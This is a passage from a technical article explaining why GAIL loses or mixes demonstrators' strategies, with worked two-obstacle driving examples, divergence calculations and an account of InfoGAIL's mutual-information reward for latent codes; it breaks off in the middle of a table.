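# Mode collapse in generative adversarial imitation learning and the latent-code methods meant to prevent it

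## Imitation from demonstrators who differ, and how GAIL works (to 2016)

Imitation learning trains a program to do a task from recordings of people, or other programs, that already do it well. *InfoGAIL* (Li, Song and Ermon, 2017) uses a typical set of recordings, in which a human driver in a racing simulator passes another car, sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right. The set contains 80 runs of 100 frames each, none labelled as a left or right pass. A program that learned this behaviour properly would pass on the left in some runs and on the right in others, and would finish whichever pass it began.

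*Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Ho and Ermon, 2016) proposed GAIL, the method that Li and colleagues set out to extend. GAIL can copy difficult physical skills from a handful of recordings. But when it learns from drivers who use different strategies, it often loses one of the strategies or mixes them together. Since 2017, researchers have tried to fix this by giving the program an extra input meant to select a strategy.

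The *state* s is the information available to the program at one moment, such as a camera image and the car's speed. The *action* a is what the program does next, such as steering, accelerating or braking. A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A *trajectory*, or run, is the sequence of states and actions from start to finish. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) defines imitation learning as learning from one or more proficient agents "collectively referred to as the expert". The singular obscures the difficulty that "the expert" may be several people who disagree, or one person who does the job in several ways. A *demonstrator mode* is one distinct strategy in the demonstrations, such as passing on the left.

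### Behaviour cloning and compounding errors

The simplest approach, *behaviour cloning*, uses supervised learning to predict the expert's action from the state. The programmer splits the trajectories into state-action pairs, shuffles them, and trains the policy to give high probability to the expert's action in each recorded state. The policy never runs in the environment during training. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that this treats the pairs as independent and so ignores the order of events within a trajectory.

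A well-known problem with cloning is that errors compound once the policy is in control. In driving, a small steering error puts the car somewhere the expert rarely went. The training data include few examples from there, so the next error is likely to be larger. *DART* (2017) recounts that an early self-driving car trained this way would drift to the edge of the road and fail to recover. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) shows that a policy that errs with probability ε in the states the expert visits can make up to T²ε mistakes over T steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, that is up to 10 mistakes, compared with an average of 0.1 if errors were independent.

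*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) later showed that longer runs need not make cloning perform worse if it uses the logarithmic loss, the total reward stays within a fixed range, and the class of policies is not too complex. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) found a much worse result for continuous actions, such as steering. Even in a stable system with a smooth, deterministic expert and imitator, the error in use can exceed the training error by a factor that grows exponentially with the length of the run. The two results are compatible because the first requires the learner to match the expert more closely than it can when policies are deterministic and actions are continuous.

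In DAgger, Ross and colleagues' own solution, the learner acts and the expert says what they would have done in each state the learner reaches. This works when the expert is available to answer. Ho and Ermon wanted a method that could learn from the expert's recordings without further questions to the expert.

### Generative adversarial networks

GAIL takes its training scheme from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced for data such as images. A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into a sample, such as a picture of a handwritten digit. The discriminator receives a real or generated picture and outputs the probability that it is real. Training alternates between some steps that make the discriminator a better classifier and one step that changes the generator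 so that the discriminator errs more often. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, if both networks are flexible enough and the discriminator reaches its best setting at every step, the generator will eventually reproduce the data distribution exactly. They also warned that, in practice, a generator trained for too long without an update to the discriminator can map many different noise inputs to the same output, a failure they named "the Helvetica scenario".

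### The GAIL objective and training loop

In GAIL the policy, acting in its environment, replaces the generator, and state-action pairs replace pictures. Ho and Ermon compare two policies through their *occupancy measures*. The occupancy measure of a policy is the discounted frequency with which it visits each state-action pair:

ρ_π(s,a) = π(a|s) · Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = s | π)

Here γ is a number just below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Each occupancy measure belongs to exactly one policy of the form π(a|s), so if the learner and the expert both have policies of this form and their occupancy measures match, the learner has copied the expert perfectly.

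Ho and Ermon reached this idea by way of inverse reinforcement learning, which first infers a cost function that makes the expert's behaviour look optimal and then trains a policy against it. They showed that, with no restriction on the cost function, the whole detour amounts to matching the expert's occupancy measure. Exact matching is no use with a finite set of recordings, because most pairs never occur in them and the learner would have to avoid every one of those. Ho and Ermon therefore replaced the exact match with a smoother penalty, which a discriminator supplies:

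min over π, max over D:  E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λH(π)

D(s,a) is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a pair came from the policy. E_π is a discounted sum over each of the policy's runs, averaged across runs, and E_E is the same for the expert's. The first two terms are large when the discriminator sorts the pairs correctly. The last term contains the entropy H(π), the discounted sum of −log π(a|s), which is high when the policy chooses its actions at random. The weight λ sets how much this randomness counts in the policy's favour. Because entropy measures how random the action is in each state, a high value doesn't ensure that the policy keeps every strategy. For example, a car that passes every obstacle on the left can score well if it jitters on the way. Ho and Ermon set λ to zero on all their tasks except one, a simulated reaching arm.

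Training repeats the following steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and record its state-action pairs.
2. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, so that D rises on the policy's pairs and falls on the expert's.
3. Take a reinforcement-learning step on the policy, with log D(s,a) as the cost of each pair. In other words, the policy earns a reward of −log D(s,a), which is high for pairs that the discriminator attributes to the expert.

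The third step needs reinforcement learning because the simulator is a black box. Unlike in a GAN, gradients cannot pass from the discriminator back to the policy. Ho and Ermon used trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy. Training this way takes a great deal of practice in the simulator. On their hardest task, a simulated humanoid, it took 1,500 rounds of 50,000 state-action pairs each.

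Papers and code differ in how they label the discriminator's inputs. In Goodfellow and colleagues' paper, D is the probability that a sample is real, the reverse of Ho and Ermon's convention. Santana notes that most modern GAIL code also gives the expert the label 1. With this labeling, the reward becomes −log(1 − D), and nothing else changes.

### What the discriminator measures

For a fixed policy, the best possible discriminator has a simple form. To find it, multiply both occupancy measures by (1 − γ), so that each sums to 1, and leave out the entropy term, which does not involve D. The objective is then a sum over state-action pairs of

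ρ_π log D + ρ_E log(1 − D)

and the discriminator can choose D separately for each pair. Setting the derivative with respect to D to zero gives ρ_π/D = ρ_E/(1 − D), and hence

D* = ρ_π / (ρ_π + ρ_E)

If a state-action pair makes up 3% of the policy's behaviour and 1% of the expert's, D* is 0.75 and the reward is 0.29. If the percentages are swapped, D* is 0.25 and the reward is 1.39. The reward is therefore higher for pairs that the policy produces less often than the expert does.

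Now put D* back into the objective, and write m for the average of the two distributions, (ρ_π + ρ_E)/2. Since ρ_π + ρ_E = 2m, the sum becomes

Σ ρ_π log(ρ_π/2m) + Σ ρ_E log(ρ_E/2m) = KL(ρ_π‖m) + KL(ρ_E‖m) − 2 log 2

where KL(p‖q) = Σ p log(p/q) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far p departs from q. The Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence is the average of the two KL terms, so

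max over D = 2·JS(ρ_π, ρ_E) − log 4

The JS divergence is symmetric and runs from 0, for identical distributions, to log 2, for distributions with no overlap. The maximum accordingly runs from −log 4, about −1.39, when the discriminator can do no better than guess, up to 0, when it can sort every pair without error. (Ho and Ermon write D_JS for the sum of the two KL terms, which is twice the usual quantity, and leave the occupancy measures unnormalised. Neither choice affects which policy comes out best.)

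With a perfect discriminator, a policy that minimises GAIL's objective also minimises the JS divergence to the expert's occupancy measure, apart from the entropy term. In practice, the discriminator takes only one gradient step per round, on a limited sample, so GAIL at best minimises this divergence approximately. The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) on GANs likewise says that learning in the game "resembles" minimising the JS divergence, and that the convergence guarantee applies to updates made directly to the functions, not to the weights of a network.

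GAIL's discriminator receives one state-action pair at a time, with no label for the strategy behind the pair and no record of which pairs belong to the same run. The policy's update adds up rewards along each of the policy's own runs, but each reward depends on a single pair. A steering movement that one of the drivers made in a given state therefore earns the same reward regardless of what the car did a few seconds earlier.

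Ho and Ermon's experiments could not have shown whether this matters. They tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. For each task, they trained an expert policy with TRPO on the true cost function, used it to produce the demonstrations, and scored the imitators on the same cost. GAIL's results were strong. From 80 short humanoid trajectories it scored about 10,200, against 9,575 for the expert and about 1,400 for behaviour cloning. One of the few exceptions was the reaching arm, where cloning did better when demonstrations were scarcest. But no data set deliberately combined experts with different strategies, and the score measured only how well a policy did the task, so a policy that had dropped half of an expert's repertoire could have scored just as well.

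### Latent codes and mutual information

A policy of the form π(a|s) cannot choose a side before a run begins and keep to it unless the state records that choice. A *latent code* can record it instead. The code is an extra input to the policy, drawn at random before a run and held fixed until the end, so the policy becomes π(a|s,c). With a two-valued code, c = 0 might come to correspond to passing on the left and c = 1 to passing on the right. GAIL's objective does not enforce this correspondence. Li and colleagues observed that a policy trained with plain GAIL could ignore the code, so they added a term that rewards *mutual information* between the code and the run.

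The mutual information between two quantities is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. If a code is 0 or 1 with equal chance, the uncertainty about it is 1 bit before anyone watches the car.

| What the policy does | Left over after seeing the side | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Code 0 always passes left, code 1 always right | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Code 0 passes left 90% of the time, code 1 passes right 90% of the time | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
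| Both codes pass left half the time | 1 bit | 0 bits |

In the middle row, an observer can guess the code from the side correctly nine times in ten, yet the mutual information is only about half its maximum. In the last row, the car uses both sides equally often, as the drivers did, but the side it takes doesn't depend on the code. A policy can therefore reproduce the drivers' variety without the code controlling it.

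### Three failures under one name

*Mode dropping* means that the learned policy reproduces only some of the demonstrators' modes, for instance by always passing on the left. *Mode mixing* means that the policy switches between strategies within one run, producing a whole trajectory that no expert produced. Li and colleagues' GAIL car did this when it passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. *Mode averaging* means that the policy takes actions between those of the experts. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a racing driver trained by behavioral cloning that steers between left and right and hits the obstacle.

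Papers often use "mode collapse" loosely for all three failures, and descriptions of the same result can differ. Li and colleagues wrote that GAIL "tries to learn an average policy", although the swerving car in their driving test was an example of mixing. Ke and colleagues then cited that work as evidence that GAIL interpolates between modes, which is averaging. Ke and colleagues also use "mode-collapsing" approvingly, for a policy that settles on one strategy and carries it out safely. From here on, "mode collapse" means only mode dropping, and "averaging" and "mixing" refer to the other two failures.

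Which tests can detect a failure also depends on its type. Counting collisions detects averaging but not dropping, since a car that always passes on the left arrives safely. Counting left and right passes detects dropping, but it can miss mixing unless someone watches whole runs.

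## What GAIL's objective asks for when experts disagree

GAIL's reward depends on one state-action pair at a time, so its objective can reach the best possible value even when many of the policy's runs don't resemble any expert's. Training can also stop before reaching that value, leaving a policy that entirely lacks one of the experts' strategies. Two driving examples, simple enough to work out by hand, show how both failures happen.

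### A perfect match that mixes strategies

Suppose a car has to pass two obstacles, one after the other. Half the experts pass both on the left and half pass both on the right. Between the obstacles, every expert returns to the middle of the road, where the state is the same whichever side they came from.

A policy could choose left with probability 0.5 at each obstacle, independently of its earlier choice. The experts also go left half the time at each obstacle, so the policy visits every state-action pair exactly as often as they do. The JS divergence between the occupancy measures is therefore 0, the best discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere, and training cannot improve the match any further. Yet half of the policy's runs switch sides between obstacles, which no expert did.

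| Run | Experts | Policy | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left-left | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Right-right | 1/2 | 1/4 | 3/8 |
| Left-right | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Right-left | 0 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

Comparing whole runs shows the difference. The KL divergence from the average of the two distributions is log(4/3) = 0.288 for the experts and ½ log(2/3) + ½ log 2 = 0.144 for the policy. The JS divergence is the mean of these, 0.216 nats (natural-log units), out of a maximum of 0.693. On Ho and Ermon's doubled scale, it is 0.432.

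With k obstacles in a row, only 2 of the 2ᵏ equally likely runs look like an expert's. The occupancy measures still match exactly.

| Obstacles | Runs that look like an expert's | JS between occupancy measures | JS between whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 25% | 0 | 0.380 |
| 5 | 6.25% | 0 | 0.574 |
| 10 | 0.2% | 0 | 0.686 |

A car that always passes on the left drops half the experts' repertoire, though each of its runs looks like an expert's. If we count only the moments when the car picks a side, its JS divergence from the experts is 0.216 for any number of obstacles, whether we compare occupancy measures or whole runs. When we compare whole runs, it ties with the coin-flipping car at two obstacles and beats it from three onwards, but the coin-flipping car scores better on GAIL's objective for any number of obstacles.

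Better training would not help here, because the coin-flipping policy is the only policy of the form π(a|s) with this occupancy measure. Matching the expert's occupancy measure exactly guarantees an exact copy of the expert's behavior only if the expert's policy also has that form. A pool of drivers who each keep to their own side does not have a policy of that form, because the side a driver takes at the second obstacle depends on the side they took at the first.

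The problem is not special to obstacles. Laroche, Tachet des Combes and Buckman (2022), in *Non-Markovian policies occupancy measures*, proved that, with discounting, any policy with memory has a memoryless counterpart with the same occupancy measure. Their proof covers the case where someone draws one of several policies at the start of each run, which is a fair description of recordings from several experts. To build the counterpart, divide the frequency of each state-action pair by the frequency of its state:

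π̃(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / ρ(s)

The counterpart can produce every run the original can, but it may also produce many others. In an example from Laroche and colleagues, a policy repeats one action a fixed number of times and then stops. With nine repeats and no discounting, the memoryless version stops with probability 1/10 at every step. Its runs last ten steps on average, but fewer than 4% of them last exactly ten. So a memoryless policy can scramble even a single expert's fixed routine if the state doesn't record how far along the routine is.

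Laroche and colleagues also point out that a policy's expected total reward depends only on its occupancy measure. A benchmark that adds up a score for each state-action pair would therefore give the coin-flipping car exactly the experts' average score.

All of this depends on the shared state in the middle. If the car's speed or camera image still showed which side it had come from, the policy could keep to that side and the discriminator could penalise a switch. A short memory can also work if it reaches back to the last choice. In one test, Li and colleagues gave the policy its last five positions, which would be too few for a car that drives straight for a while between obstacles.

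### Why matching pairs does not match runs

Ke and colleagues proved a general relation between the two comparisons. It holds for all f-divergences, a family that includes the KL and JS divergences and has the form D_f(p,q) = Σ q·f(p/q) for a convex function f. Their Theorem 1 is:

D_f(expert's trajectories, policy's trajectories) ≥ D_f(expert's state-action pairs, policy's state-action pairs)

For the proof, imagine drawing a run and then picking one step of it at random. Once we know the run, the chance of picking any particular pair is the same whoever drove it. Moving from runs to pairs therefore only adds up the probabilities of different runs, and because f is convex, adding them up can lower the divergence but never raise it. (The theorem weights all steps equally. The argument also works with discounting, if earlier steps are more likely to be picked.)

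In the two-obstacle example, the state-action pair "left at the first obstacle" occurs in both left-left and left-right runs. Half of the experts' runs are left-left and none are left-right, while the policy's runs are 1/4 left-left and 1/4 left-right. The policy's excess of left-right runs offsets its shortage of left-left runs, so the pair occurs in half of the runs in both cases.

The inequality guarantees that a policy that matches the experts' runs also matches their pairs, but not the reverse. The divergence between pairs can be 0 while the divergence between runs is 0.216 or 0.686. GAIL minimises the divergence between pairs, which puts no upper limit on the divergence between runs. Ke and colleagues say they care about matching runs, but they match pairs because the number of possible runs grows exponentially with length, so nobody could collect enough samples to compare runs directly.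 Their estimate of the divergence between pairs is also a lower bound, because a real discriminator may be worse than the best possible one.

### How training loses a strategy

GAIL's objective does count mode dropping as an error. If experts pass an obstacle on the left and right equally often but the policy always goes left, the best discriminator outputs 1/(1 + 0.5) = 0.667 on the left, and the reward −log D is 0.405. On the right it outputs 0/(0 + 0.5) = 0, so the reward there is unbounded. A policy that matched the experts would earn 0.693 on both sides. The discriminator's output therefore gives the policy the signal it needs to improve, which is a higher reward for going right.

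The policy's update draws only on state-action pairs that the current policy has produced, so it doesn't use that output on the right. Ho and Ermon write that their method "explores randomly" to find which actions would bring the policy closer to the expert. If the car never goes right, none of the recorded pairs carries the large reward, so the reward doesn't affect the update.

Real policies rarely give an action a probability of exactly zero. Let p be the probability of going right, and suppose the policy computes p from a single adjustable score by the usual logistic function. With the rewards held fixed, the average push on that score is

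p(1 − p) × (reward on the right − reward on the left)

The table gives its size when the discriminator is at its best for each value of p.

| p | Reward on the left | Reward on the right | Average push towards the right | Chance of any right pass in 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.44 | 1.79 | 0.122 | almost 100% |
| 1% | 0.41 | 3.93 | 0.035 | 63% |
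| 0.1% | 0.41 | 6.22 | 0.006 | 10% |

As right passes become rarer, the reward for them grows only logarithmically, while the factor p shrinks in proportion. As their share falls from 10% to 0.1%, the reward rises about three and a half times and the push falls to about a twentieth. At 0.1%, most batches of 100 runs contain no right pass. The push always points towards the even split, so a perfect discriminator and unlimited practice would eventually restore the lost side, but practical training has neither.

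Ordinary GANs have a version of the same problem. *Generative Adversarial Network for Probabilistic Forecast of Random Dynamical System* (2021) observes that the generator's step involves only the region where it already produces samples, so the generator has "no mechanism" for spreading to data outside that region.

The push explains why a rare strategy is slow to recover, but something has to make it rare first. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation for reinforcement learning with fixed rewards. Let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i and aᵢ its advantage, meaning its reward minus the policy's average reward. Under idealised training,

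d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

Suppose a car passes left 40% of the time, passes right 30% of the time and crashes the other 30%, with a reward of 1 for any safe pass and 0 for a crash. Passing left and passing right both have an advantage of 0.3. The training update multiplies each advantage by the outcome's probability p, which gives 0.12 for left and 0.09 for right, so the left's lead grows although the two sides are equally good. In a grid world with several equally rewarding corners, policies trained with two standard methods put most of their probability on a single corner, even with an entropy bonus. When Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by the estimated probability of its outcome, which cancels the factor p, the policy covered all the corners.

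The claim that collapse is unavoidable is too strong, even for fixed rewards. Once the car has stopped crashing, both sides earn the average reward, so both advantages are zero and, by the formula, the drift stops. Sampling noise or a small difference in reward is then needed to eliminate one side. GAIL's reward should also help prevent collapse, because it falls for whichever side the policy overuses. But this correction happens only as fast as the discriminator learns. With one discriminator step per round, the rewards are nearly fixed over short periods, so an early lead has some time to grow.

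### What the policy can represent

So far, the policy could assign any probabilities to left and right. With continuous actions, the policy is often a single Gaussian, a bell curve centred on one steering angle. Lee, Choi and Oh (2018), in *Maximum Causal Tsallis Entropy Imitation Learning*, object that one peak cannot represent an expert who does two different things in the same state. Such a policy cannot reproduce the coin flip, so it must either settle on one side or compromise between the two. Ke and colleagues note that minimising the JS divergence can lead to either result, depending on the task, the demonstrations and the starting point.

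A single peak also makes a lost strategy harder to find again. Suppose a left pass has a steering value of −1, a right pass has a value of +1, and the policy is a Gaussian centred on −1 with a standard deviation of 0.25. About 3 samples in 100,000 fall past the midpoint, and practically none come near +1. No expert took the actions in between, so the best discriminator outputs 1 there and the reward is 0. Small random variations in steering therefore lower the reward long before they reach the other strategy.

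GAIL's objective includes an entropy bonus as a possible remedy, but Ho and Ermon gave it a weight of only 0.001 on the one task where they used it. In a choice between two sides, that weight adds at most 0.0007 for perfect randomness, compared with a reward of 0.405 for going left. A larger weight would help more while both sides are still in use. Once one side is rare, though, the bonus pushes the score by λp(1 − p) log((1 − p)/p), which contains the same vanishing factor p. The bonus could have no effect in Li and colleagues' driving tests because they fixed the width of the Gaussian, and therefore its entropy.

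Lee and colleagues instead gave the policy several Gaussians with adjustable weights. Such a mixture can represent both sides, but its peaks can still drift together. Its usual entropy has no exact formula, and they argue that the approximations used in practice do little to keep the peaks apart. They replaced it with a different measure of randomness, the Tsallis entropy ½E[1 − π(a|s)], which has an exact formula for their mixtures and grows as the peaks spread. In their first simulation study, the new policy learned several strategies with no loss of performance, whereas a single Gaussian and a more conventional mixture lost some performance. The entropy bonus rewards spread whether or not it matches what the experts did, so pulling the peaks towards the experts' actions still depends on the discriminator.

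### What the discriminator can detect

The calculations above also assumed a perfect discriminator. In *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) proved that neural-network discriminators with n parameters cannot tell a distribution from a random sample of it, to within an error ε, once the sample has roughly n/ε² items (ignoring logarithmic factors). Such a discriminator would not detect a generator that produced only those items. Giving the discriminator more real data would not change this, because the limit comes from the size of the network.

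A discriminator of unlimited power has the opposite fault, because it could memorise the demonstrations and reject a perfect imitator for not repeating them exactly. Arora and colleagues showed that the JS divergence between a high-dimensional Gaussian and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum, because the sample consists of isolated points. GAIL therefore needs a limited discriminator, which may fail to detect some lack of variety.

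In a follow-up, *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) looked for this lack of variety in practice. They generated batches of faces and searched for near-duplicates, using the same principle that makes a shared birthday more likely than not in a group of 23 people. For one common type of GAN, a batch of about 400 faces had at least an even chance of containing a duplicate. This suggests that the GAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the 200,000-plus pictures in its training set. In what they call a crude first test, variety grew almost in proportion to the size of the discriminator before levelling off.

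These results are about images and variety on a scale of thousands of items. They make it plausible that GAIL would lose small differences among the left passes. They don't explain the loss of every right pass well, since even a small network can learn that half the experts' steering goes one way and none of the policy's does. Still, a small distance under a restricted discriminator does not guarantee that the generator covers all modes, a general warning repeated in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory.

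### Starting from a cloned policy

Ho and Ermon started every training run from random weights, but suggested that starting from a policy trained by behavioral cloning would greatly reduce how much interaction with the environment was needed. Li and colleagues started from such a policy. The effect on the learned strategies depends on what the policy can represent.

If the policy can have two peaks, cloning can give it both strategies in about the right proportions, at the point where the push in the table above is zero. That is a far better start than a random one, but it doesn't guarantee that both strategies survive. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) fine-tunes policies that have already learned several strategies from data, and it adds a reward for diverse trajectories because further reinforcement learning can make those policies collapse.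 The reinforcement learning in that work uses rewards from a task rather than a discriminator, so the risk for GAIL could be smaller.

If the policy has a single peak, initialising it by cloning tends to start the car between the strategies. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (2026) reports that deterministic cloning followed an averaged path on all four of its synthetic tasks and completed no runs. GAIL could then improve on the average by moving the policy towards whichever strategy first earned more reward, but the policy would drop the other strategy. The rewards may also provide little guidance at first, because they are all close to zero and barely differ if the discriminator can easily distinguish the policy's behaviour from the experts'. *Feature-Based vs. GAN-Based Learning from Demonstrations* (Li, Hutter and Krause, 2025) lists this saturation as a common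 problem early in training.

### Why an extra input is not enough

A latent code gives the policy the memory it lacked in the two-obstacle example, so the car can go left at both obstacles when c = 0 and right at both when c = 1. But GAIL's discriminator does not receive the code, and the objective depends only on the occupancy measure averaged over codes, so several very different policies are equally good under it.

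| What the policy does with the code | JS between occupancy measures | Runs that look like an expert's |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and flips a coin at each obstacle | 0 | 50% |
| 0 means left-left, 1 means right-right | 0 | 100% |
| 0 means left-right, 1 means right-left | 0 | 0% |

The first two terms of the objective don't penalise the policy for ignoring the code. The entropy term even favours ignoring it, since a coin flip has entropy log 2 at each obstacle and a policy that follows the code has none. Li and colleagues used GAIL with a code of this kind as the baseline in their experiments. The last row of the table shows a different problem, because the code fully determines the run and every run is still wrong.

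A policy with a single peak can benefit from the code, because it cannot otherwise go both left and right from the same state. But if it already goes left for both values of the code, it would still have to try going right under one of them to learn that doing so is rewarded.

### Two descriptions from 2025

As recently as 2025, two reviews both called GAIL's failure mode collapse but described it differently. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis write that the policy "averages over diverse strategies, producing blurry, unrealistic behaviors". Li, Hutter and Krause write that it may produce "only a narrow subset of trajectories that reliably fool the discriminator".

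The first description fits a policy whose action distribution has a single peak, especially if the policy is initialized with behavioral cloning. It fits GAIL's reward less well, because that reward is lowest for the in-between actions that no expert takes. The car that switches sides between obstacles could also be called "unrealistic," but it never steers down the middle, so averaging does not explain its behavior.

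The second description fits the loss of a strategy through on-policy training. It comes from a review of methods whose discriminators receive short sequences of states without actions, but the mechanism is the same because the policy still collects rewards only for what it does. The part about fooling the discriminator is not quite right for the car that always goes left, since a good discriminator assigns its passes a 0.667 probability of coming from the policy. The car keeps going left because the policy has no experience of anything better.

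## Codes tied to behaviour by mutual information: InfoGAIL and latent intentions (2017)

In 2017, two groups independently gave the policy a reward for using its latent code. In both methods, an extra network predicts from the policy's behaviour which code the policy received, and the policy gets a higher reward when the prediction is right. Li and colleagues called their method InfoGAIL and tested it mainly on driving. Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues worked with simulated robots and called the code a "latent intention" in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*.

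In most of the two groups' own tests, policies trained with this reward kept strategies that plain GAIL lost or mixed. But the reward depends only on how much the policy's behaviours differ from each other, not on whether they match the demonstrators' strategies. In one test by Hausman and colleagues, the policy learned two ways of doing a task that the experts had always done the same way.

### The mixture-of-experts model

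Li and colleagues assume that a code c, drawn at random from a distribution p(c), determines which expert policy produces each demonstration. That policy then acts for the whole run. They treat p(c) as known before training, and the link between codes and expert policies as unknown. The demonstrations need no labels, but the user must specify how many strategies there are and how often each one occurs. In the experiments, the number of codes always equalled the true number of strategies, and every code was equally likely.

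The learner is a single policy network π(a|s,c) that takes the state s and the code c as input. With two strategies, the code is [1,0] or [0,1]. A policy of this form can represent drivers who each keep to their own side, but training must still make its actions depend on the code.

### The bound on mutual information

In symbols, the mutual information between the code and a run τ is

I(c;τ) = H(c) − H(c|τ) = H(c) + E[log P(c|τ)]

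Here P(c|τ) is the true probability of each code given the run, and the average is over the policy's own runs. Calculating it exactly means asking how likely every action in the run would have been under every code, which is slow when each state includes an image. Li and colleagues instead borrow an approximation that Chen, Duan and colleagues (2016), in *InfoGAN*, had used for pictures. A network Q takes the place of P, and the two are related by an identity:

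E[log P(c|τ)] = E[log Q(c|τ)] + E[KL(P(·|τ) ‖ Q(·|τ))]

A KL divergence is never negative, so leaving it out gives a lower bound:

L_I(π,Q) = E[log Q(c|τ)] + H(c) ≤ I(c;τ)

The two sides differ by the average KL divergence, so they are equal when Q's probabilities are correct. In the earlier example of the car that follows its code nine times in ten, the mutual information is 0.53 bits.

| Probability that Q gives to the likelier code | L_I in bits |
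|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.20 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.32 |
| 99.9% | 0.00 |

The bound is exact when Q outputs 90%, but an overconfident Q can make it as loose as a Q whose output doesn't depend on the run. Training Q therefore raises L_I towards the true mutual information, and training the policy raises the mutual information itself. L_I can be at most H(c), which is 1 bit for two equally likely codes.

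There was good reason to expect this to work, because Chen and colleagues had trained a GAN on handwritten digits with ten equally likely codes, and the bound quickly reached its maximum of log 10, or about 2.30 nats. Each code largely came to correspond to one digit, although the network had no labels, whereas the codes had little effect on the pictures when the extra term was left out. When Chen and colleagues matched each code to a digit and used the codes to classify pictures, the error rate was 5%.

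### From whole runs to single pairs

A network that reads whole runs of images would need a lot of computation, so Li and colleagues replaced Q(c|τ) with Q(c|s,a), which receives one state-action pair. The result is still a lower bound on I(c;τ), because a pair taken from a run can't carry more information about the code than the run does, but the bound can be much looser. Suppose a car always takes the side its code specifies, but only a quarter of the frames show which side that is. The whole run carries 1 bit of information about the code, while the average pair carries 0.25 bits.

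The policy can therefore get more reward by revealing its code earlier and for longer, for example by drifting left well before the obstacle. If no expert does that, the discriminator should lower the reward for it. The effect is also milder because the policy maximises its total reward over a run. *Diversity is All You Need* (Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) used a similar reward, based on single states, for an agent that starts in a hallway leading to a large room. The behaviours for different codes shared the hallway and separated in the room.

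After this change, Q judges behaviour one step at a time, as the discriminator does.

### One round of training

InfoGAIL's objective is GAIL's with the bound subtracted:

min over π and Q, max over D:  E_π[log D(s,a)] + E_E[log(1 − D(s,a))] − λ₁L_I(π,Q) − λ₂H(π)

One round of training goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of codes from p(c).
2. Run the policy once for each code, keeping the code fixed throughout the run.
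3. Take a gradient step on the discriminator, using the policy's pairs and the experts' pairs. The discriminator doesn't receive the codes.
4. Take a gradient step on Q, so that it gives a higher probability to the code behind each of the policy's pairs.
5. Take a TRPO step on the policy. Leaving out the entropy term, the reward for each pair is −log D(s,a) + λ₁ log Q(c|s,a).

The last term is never positive, but only differences in its value matter. *Learning more skills through optimistic exploration* (2021) adds log N, for N equally likely codes, to make the scale easier to read in related methods. The reward is then 0 when the network gives every code equal probability and log N when it always gives the correct code probability 1.

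Suppose the car passes on the right 60% of the time under code 1 and 40% of the time under code 0. Overall it uses both sides equally, as the experts do, so the discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere and gives the policy no reason to change. But a well-trained Q gives code 1 a probability of 60% after a right pass and 40% after a left pass. Under code 1, a right pass therefore earns an extra reward of log 0.6 = −0.51 and a left pass earns log 0.4 = −0.92, so the policy shifts further towards passing on the right. Under code 0 it shifts further towards passing on the left for the same reason. The extra reward can thus amplify an accidental difference between the codes until each has its own side.

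The extra reward does much less to bring back a strategy that has almost disappeared. Suppose the car goes right 1% of the time under code 1 and 0.1% under code 0. With λ₁ = 1 and both networks optimal, the average push towards the right under code 1 is 0.041 from the discriminator and 0.006 from Q. Both are small because the policy rarely passes on the right.

### Q never trains on the experts' data

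Step 4 uses only the policy's own pairs because nobody knows which code belongs to which demonstration. Chen and colleagues likewise describe training Q in their own method on samples that the generator has "dreamed" up. The experts' data enter InfoGAIL only through the discriminator, which doesn't receive the code as input, so nothing in the objective directly ties a code to an expert's strategy.

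Three policies for the two-obstacle example show what this leaves undetermined. All three match the experts' state-action pairs exactly. The information about the code is averaged over only the pairs where the car picks a side.

| What the policy does with the code | JS between occupancy measures | Information about the code | Runs that look like an expert's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it and flips a coin at each obstacle | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |
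| 0 means left-left, 1 means right-right | 0 | 1 bit | 100% |
| 0 means left-right, 1 means right-left | 0 | 1 bit | 0% |

Unlike plain GAIL, InfoGAIL rules out the coin-flipping car, because its objective includes a mutual-information term. But that objective has the same value for the car that copies the experts and the car that switches sides in every run.

The code can also represent the wrong difference in behaviour. Suppose drivers pass a single obstacle on either side, and on each side half pass close to it and half pass wide.

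| Code 0 | Code 1 | JS between occupancy measures | Information about the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, close or wide | Right, close or wide | 0 | 1 bit |
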